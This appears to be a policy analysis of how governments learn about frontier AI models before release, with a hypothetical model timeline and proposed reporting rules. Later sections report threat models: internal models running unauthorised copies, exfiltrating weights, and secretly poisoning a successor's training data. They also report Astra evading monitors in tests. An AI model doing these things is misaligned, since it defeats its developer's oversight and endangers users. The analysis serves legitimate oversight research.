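The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July. ENISA was among the foreign organisations that lost their chance of access.

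According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Commerce apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. So the warning came after Fable 5 was already in use, and not from a filing by the developer. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because Commerce had neither formally tested the model nor agreed on a threshold for what was too dangerous.

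The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a chatbot receives its answers, not its weights, and most of those answers don't exist yet when the user gets access. BIS has said that such potential access doesn't count as an export, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Commerce could instead have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that BIS rescinded in May 2025.

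According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June, before launching its GPT-5.6 models, that under pressure from the administration it would at first give them only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Officials therefore knew enough about an unreleased model to influence who could use it, even though no federal law required OpenAI to tell them anything. Like Project Glasswing, this limited release probably counted as deployment under California law, so OpenAI's transparency report would have been due then.

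In June, officials used export law in Anthropic's case and informal pressure in OpenAI's. The only known version of the voluntary framework dates from 31 July, more than a month after either decision. Reddy therefore slightly oversimplifies in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* by writing that the government used the voluntary system to shape the terms of both models' release.

### Whether this is licensing

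In section 3(c) of the order, the White House wrote that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Several critics think the government has created one anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and an October 2026 Lawfare article describes a "de facto AI model licensing system".

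Their argument rests on what happens to a developer that doesn't cooperate. Commerce showed on 12 June that it was willing to cut customers off from a leading model. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits on its own launch. After that, any developer planning a release had good reason to get the government's agreement first, regardless of the order's wording on licences.

The disclaimer is weaker than it looks because it covers only what section 3 authorises. It doesn't prevent Commerce from using its export powers, which come from other laws. A better argument that the framework isn't a licence is that developers aren't legally required to join it. A developer that declined would break no rule and owe no fine. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without an act of Congress or an existing statute to rely on, and courts would probably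 stop any attempt quickly.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June 2026. It is harder to judge whether it fits later releases, because no public case shows what happens when a developer refuses a government request. In some ways a developer is worse off than under a real licensing law, which would normally have published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Transformer called the June system "the worst version" of licensing for this reason. It added that the government was already at odds with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Commerce was worried about safety or punishing a company it disliked.

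The James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, and preferred voluntary testing a few weeks before release. But the June cases happened without a law creating one. A law with clear limits might give officials less room to act for political reasons than vague powers borrowed from export control.

### What the government has withheld

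The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

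Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. The government produced 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the following, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists:

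- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order also created
- documents identifying the "trusted partners"
- records identifying the legal authority for both schemes

On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

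The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged discussions within the government. The privilege exemption is the weakest for a finished framework, since courts don't generally let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted. Classification is much harder to challenge, and it makes sense for the hacking tests, which developers could otherwise train their models to fail. It's harder to justify classifying a list of the framework's legal authorities, which seems unlikely to help an attacker.

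The federal framework is more secretive than California's or New York's because the public can read neither the filings nor the rules. Those states keep the filings confidential, but anyone can read their rules about who must file, when, and what officials may do with the documents.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls.

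The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by 31 December, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

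An auditor could see an unreleased model long before any government does. But the auditor works for the developer, and public descriptions of the accord don't mention a duty to report findings to the government before release. If the auditor found a serious danger, the developer would apparently decide whether to tell the federal government.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in how much must happen before a developer can use or release a model.

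| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing or deploying a frontier model, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Planning to release an advanced model | Planning to deploy a frontier model, including internally |
| What the government or evaluators get | Model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports | Evaluations by independent organisations | Safety frameworks, incident reports and direct access for government evaluators |
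| Approval or delay | No approval step, but the government can block a model | Approval before release | Tests before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version with four other members on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The table lists the filings in that version, as summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It has no binding federal safety standards, so the government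 would mostly learn what developers and their auditors thought of a model. Officials who disagreed with those assessments would have to use the power to block the model.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the only one of the three that would clearly create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This would help developers if the law also gave them published standards. The bill might face a constitutional challenge, because a rule that requires permission to publish is suspect under the First Amendment. If courts treated a model or its answers as protected speech, the government would probably have to set clear criteria, decide promptly, allow court review and bear the burden of justifying each refusal.

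**The SAFE AI Act** would give the government the earliest and most direct view of new models. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER instead rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

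Model X illustrates the difference. Its engineers start using an unfinished version on 10 May, the 40th day of training. The SAFE draft would require evaluators to test that version before the engineers used it, if internal use by a few engineers counts as deployment. MONITOR would allow the developer to use the model internally all summer and would require approval only for the release. FRONTIER would not require approval at all, though the government could intervene if it learned of a danger.

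The SAFE draft also covers the use of AI to speed up AI research, a risk that California's internal-use summaries can leave out. Commerce's testing centre could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

That would give a small office a very large power, and its independence is already in doubt. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If evaluators inside a company answered to the president's staff, its competitors and critics could reasonably wonder who else would see what the evaluators learned. This concern applies to all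 three proposals, since each puts its regulator in Commerce, but it matters most where the government does the testing itself.

The SAFE draft's other weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, those measures would begin around 1 September 2028, a year after the launch of Model X. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have no routine way of finding out about one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as limited to a "serious and immediate danger".

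Anthropic has offered Congress a narrower plan. According to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), its draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to Commerce. This would give the government early warning if the assessment came before release, but the draft would only require periodic assessments of a company and its models.

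None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help bills with mainly Democratic support, but Trump can still veto them.

### Attempts to override state laws

Until this autumn, most federal efforts on frontier AI would have removed filing duties instead of adding them. In the spring of 2025, Republicans tried to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws through a ten-year moratorium on their enforcement. After doubts arose about whether the proposal complied with Senate budget rules, the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving certain broadband funds, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the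 budget bill.

At the time, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed them among the three most significant state proposals on frontier AI. If the moratorium had passed, developers would probably not have to give any American authority the filings that those laws now require.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some broadband funding at risk for states with such laws. But a president can't repeal a state statute by order, so the state laws stay in force unless a court or Congress acts.

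Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws made it harmful overall.

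The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. That could have blocked New York's proposal for stricter rules, which includes independent audits. The sponsors then narrowed the override, and Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. So would MONITOR and the SAFE draft, whose sponsors describe it as a minimum standard. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

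Supporters of a federal override of state laws argue that a developer shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different regulators. So far the burden is much smaller, because New York copied most of its law from California's. If Congress set a minimum standard, New York might accept federal incident reports in place of state ones, but the developer of Model X would probably still have to send its internal-use summaries to both states.

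## One model followed from training plan to public release

Suppose this time that the developer of Model X fixes its compute plan on 1 January 2027 and starts training on 1 February. Its staff begin using the model on 1 June, selected companies get it on 1 September, and the public gets it on 1 November. Training uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and both state thresholds.

The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, has registered in New York and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It already has a confirmed safety framework from its older models. Engineers in San Francisco and Manhattan use Model X. The partner companies are all outside the EU and use the model for their own work, so giving it to them counts as deployment under the state laws but doesn't place it on the EU market. The developer assesses the catastrophic risk from its own use on 10 July and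 files its state summaries on the last day of each quarter.

### Who learns what, and when

If the developer files everything on the last permitted day and volunteers nothing, each audience learns the following. A dash means nothing new.

| Date in 2027 | Event | European Commission | OES | New York office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Compute plan fixed | – | – | Already has the company's name and owners | Company's name, if New York has listed it |
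| 15 January | EU notice due | Estimated compute | – | – | – |
| 1 February | Training starts | – | – | – | – |
| 31 March | State summaries due | – | Nothing on Model X | Nothing on Model X | – |
| 1 June | Internal use starts | – | – | – | – |
| 30 June | State summaries due | – | Nothing on Model X | Nothing on Model X | – |
| 10 July | Developer assesses internal use | – | – | – | – |
| 1 September | Partner access; transparency report due | Can read the public report | Can read the public report | Can read the public report | The model's existence, intended uses and risk results |
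| 30 September | State summaries due | – | Summary of the July assessment | Summary of the July assessment | – |
| 1 November | Release; EU Model Report due | Full test results and safeguards | – | – | The model itself |

The Commission hears about Model X seven and a half months before anyone else, but it receives only a compute figure. It doesn't learn when training ended, when staff started using the model or what they use it for. It receives its next scheduled document 290 days after the notice, on the day the public gets the model.

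The developer's staff use Model X for 92 days, from 1 June to 1 September, while no American authority has a filing that mentions it. The developer can lawfully leave the model out of its 30 June summaries because it hasn't yet assessed the model's use. Its own framework determines whether it may wait 39 days to make that assessment, and that framework must cover how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer can probably let twenty engineers pilot the model in June, but it probably can't give the model to the whole company without a review.

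Oddly, state officials first learn of Model X in September from the developer's website, 29 days before they receive the confidential summary. Some of the summary's content may already be public by then, because the transparency report has to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its framework, including the one from July. The developer could argue, with good reason, that California's legislators deliberately moved assessments of internal use from the public documents to the confidential ones. If that is right, OES and the New York office first read about the risks of this internal use 121 days after it began.

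The July assessment may also be out of date by September. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies can keep retraining an in-house system and connecting it to new tools, since no customers depend on a stable version. Neither state defines which changes require an update between quarterly filings. Suppose engineers let Model X launch training runs by itself from 20 July. The September summary could accurately describe the July assessment, even though the model did not have that permission when it was assessed.

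### Changing one fact at a time

If Model X were instead trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would still be at five times the EU threshold, so the EU dates would stay the same. Neither state law would apply, because the model would be below 10^26 FLOP. OES and the New York office would get no summary of its use, and the developer would not have to publish a transparency report in September or at any other time. The public could first hear of the model at its launch. This could happen even with the developer's best model yet, if more efficient training kept its compute below the state threshold.

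If the developer has no plan to sell Model X in the EU, it probably doesn't have to notify the Commission, at least while only its American staff use the model. The dates under state law stay the same. No authority would then have a filing about the model during the eight months between the compute plan and partner access, and governments would learn of it from a web page at the same time as everyone else. If the developer also dropped the partners and the public release, the two 30 September summaries would be the only required documents to mention the model, and neither would be public.

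Without partner access, the transparency report is due on 1 November instead of 1 September. The 30 September summaries then reach the two state offices 32 days before the public learns anything. Of the four changes, only this one makes the summaries an early warning of the release, and it does so by delaying the transparency report. The same dates would apply if the partners received the model mainly to test it for the developer.

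The last change is that on 20 August, the developer's testers find that Model X can break into well-defended networks without human help. Finding a dangerous ability is not a critical safety incident in either state or a serious incident in the EU, so the discovery itself triggers no report. If the tests are part of an assessment under the developer's framework, the developer has to include the results in the transparency report on 1 September, 12 days later. The state offices learn of the ability on 30 September if the developer has reassessed its internal use by then. The Commission gets the details in the Model Report on 1 November.

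The 12-day interval is mostly luck. If the testers had made the discovery on 10 September, the partners would already have had the model and the transparency report would have been online. The November release would require a new report only if the developer had substantially modified the model in the meantime.

A cautious response also delays the deadline for the public transparency report. If the developer responds to the August discovery by postponing partner access until December to build better safeguards, the report isn't due until December either. The public then waits three months longer for a required warning, unless the developer chooses to publish one earlier.

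### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI published an early warning when it was in much the same position. On the evening of 6 August 2026, it concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had told one news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

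OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Later in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed something closer to a training plan. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. No American law required OpenAI to disclose this.

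On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days".

If Astra took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI had to publish a transparency report by 3 September. The public learned of the danger 27 days earlier, from the company's voluntary announcement. On the default quarterly schedule, OpenAI could have sent OES a summary almost four weeks after that deadline.

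OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, and it probably served as the transparency report. Its section on internal deployment describes encryption of the model's weights, monitoring that can alert a human to stop the model's work, and a period of restricted use before more staff got access. It doesn't give the date internal use began.

### How long and how capably models work before release

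Companies usually say when they release a model and sometimes say what it could do before then, but they rarely say when their staff started using it. This is the main weakness in the evidence on the gap between internal use and public release. The dates for recent models therefore mostly give only a minimum length for that gap.

| Unreleased model | When the public learned of its abilities | Outside access | Where the public learned of them |
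|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | July 2025 | None yet; a better version planned within months | Company staff |
| OpenAI's model for the First Proof challenge | 20 February 2026 | None announced with the results | Company post |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, six weeks after internal use began | Partners, from April | Company's system card |
| OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face hack | 21 July 2026 | Never intended | Company post |
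| Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Company post |
| OpenAI's model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts | October 2026 | None at the time | Company's files on GitHub |

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model on its own found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The public learned of this 42 days after staff got access, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

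It is unclear whether that news was a voluntary announcement, a legally required disclosure, or both. Anthropic wrote that it thought documenting the model was important even without a general release, and it had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't making generally available. But if Glasswing was a deployment, California law required Anthropic to disclose most of this information that month anyway.

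OES may have learned of the model a little earlier. If the February review counted as an assessment of catastrophic risk and Anthropic filed on a calendar-quarter schedule, its summary would have arrived around 31 March, a week before the announcement. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened. Anthropic's voluntary reporting also had a gap, because its most recent risk report, from February, discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

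The mathematics manuscripts are the clearest case of a capability that OpenAI did not have to disclose in any filing. In October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). It sorted them into 372 groups of related results and said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

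Even if OpenAI had filed a fully compliant internal-use summary with OES the day before, it would not have had to mention that the model could solve hundreds of research problems, because proving theorems isn't a catastrophic risk. The ability is still relevant to safety, because a model that reasons this well may be good at other things, such as research on its successor.

Astra's abilities also first became public through mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, 33 days before launch, credited an internal version of the model with solving ten problems, using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000 in total. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February, presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge. The olympiad model dates to July 2025, when neither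 state law existed. An OpenAI researcher later said that a "much better version" would come out in the following months, according to The Decoder.

The prototype from the Hugging Face hack is different because OpenAI never meant to release it. According to Gizmodo, the company said so in a later update to its post about the incident, and added that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model. A model like this never gets a transparency report, so the public might never have heard of it without the hack.

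In these six cases, the public never appears to have first learned of a capability from a document that existed only because the law required it. This is partly because California's law has been in force only since January 2026 and New York's hasn't taken effect, and partly because the filings due earliest are confidential by design.

The sample is also skewed because it includes only cases that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose. They had reasons to do so, since mathematical results impress customers and recruits, and Hugging Face would have known about the hack anyway. A company that kept an unreleased model secret would not appear in the table, so voluntary disclosure looks more reliable here than it probably is.

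*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap between having a model in-house and releasing it has shortened since GPT-4. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, while outside safety testing of GPT-5 in 2025 lasted three weeks. But the three weeks cover only the time that the evaluation organisation METR had the model. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI may have been testing it for longer, so the gap may have shrunk less than the comparison suggests.

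They also give a reason to expect longer gaps in future. A company whose model greatly speeds up AI research may prefer to keep it in-house, because selling it would speed up competitors' research too. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for a different reason, mainly its hacking skills, but the decision shows that a leading company will keep its best model from the general public when it sees a strong enough reason.

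### Why internal use worries researchers

A developer's staff can usually do more with a model than customers can. According to Kwon and Casper, an in-house model may have permission to read the company's code, change experiments and start training runs, and staff may also use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request because the developer hasn't trained it to refuse. The engineers who start using Model X in June could therefore have a more powerful and less restricted version than customers get in November.

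In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), Acharya and Delaney describe three ways such a model could cause harm by itself. It could run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers, send its own weights elsewhere, or corrupt the development of later models. They also consider the model a valuable target for spies and thieves, and think the industry's security is probably too weak to stop the most capable attackers.

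Sabotage of a successor model is the hardest of these to notice from outside. Suppose Model X writes much of the training data for the developer's next model and secretly includes examples that teach that model to ignore certain security warnings. The developer might release the new model a year later without knowing about this flaw. Its transparency report would describe tests of its abilities, but those tests might not cover the flaw.

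In 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research were concerned that a small group inside a company could gain unusual power from AI systems that nobody outside could see. They also studied the danger of models misusing their access to weights and training systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites their work on both dangers.

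It is uncertain how likely any of this is, but there is some evidence on the conditions for it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Testers had told the model to evade the monitors, so these tests measured its ability to do so, not its inclination. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. An Astra-class model thus seems less inclined to misbehave than the older model but better able to hide it.

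Ordinary security flaws matter too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff had presumably already looked for such flaws, which is a good reason to give outsiders access before release.

A long period of internal use can make a model safer, because developers use some of it to find problems while relatively few people have access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught the unwanted behaviour of its long-running model this way. The company also based part of Astra's public safeguards on what it had learned in-house. Cutting Model X's internal use before partner access from 92 days to ten could make it more dangerous for customers. The lack of disclosure is a stronger complaint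 than the length, since nobody outside the company has to be told during those 92 days what the model can do or what it has permission to do.

### Earlier and fuller reports

Delaney and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would change the dates for Model X considerably. It would cover any in-house system that is riskier than the developer's public ones, whatever its training compute. That includes the version with 5 × 10^25 FLOP if it is more capable than the developer's released models. The developer would need to argue, with evidence, that using the model in-house is acceptably safe. If something undermined that argument, the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator an update. Quarterly reports would remain, to catch small changes that add up.

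If the developer had to file its first report on Model X within 14 days of starting internal use, the state offices would learn about the model by 15 June. Currently, they first read about it on the developer's website on 1 September and get the confidential summary on 30 September. Under the proposal, a discovery on 20 August would reach them by 3 September, even without partner access.

The report would have to cover the means, motive and opportunity for harm, both by the model and by the developer's own employees. For the model, means are its abilities, motive is any sign that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and opportunity is what its permissions and monitoring would let it do. A developer that argued only that Model X wasn't capable enough to escape would need a new argument when the model improved.

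Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what developers should disclose. They want to know how long a model typically works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Developers would also report scores on a few benchmarks of AI research skill every 90 days, or after a major update if that came sooner. OES would learn much more about Model X from these facts than from a statement that the developer had found the risk acceptable.

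The main objection is commercial. A report in June could reveal a new model five months before launch, and news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to hurry too. Charnock and colleagues would give regulators the details and the public only a general summary, which would address most of these concerns if the regulator can keep the details confidential. They accept that this can't fully protect a developer from embarrassment, since officials may not like what they read.

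Frequent reports would also take up developers' time, because staff may try many versions of a model in a month. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report only on the riskiest of several similar models and reuse recent tests. That would keep the work manageable, but the developer would still decide which model is riskiest and whether a change has undermined its safety argument. Kwon and Casper call the underlying problem circular because regulators need information about in-house systems to know what to ask for, and only the developer has it. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.
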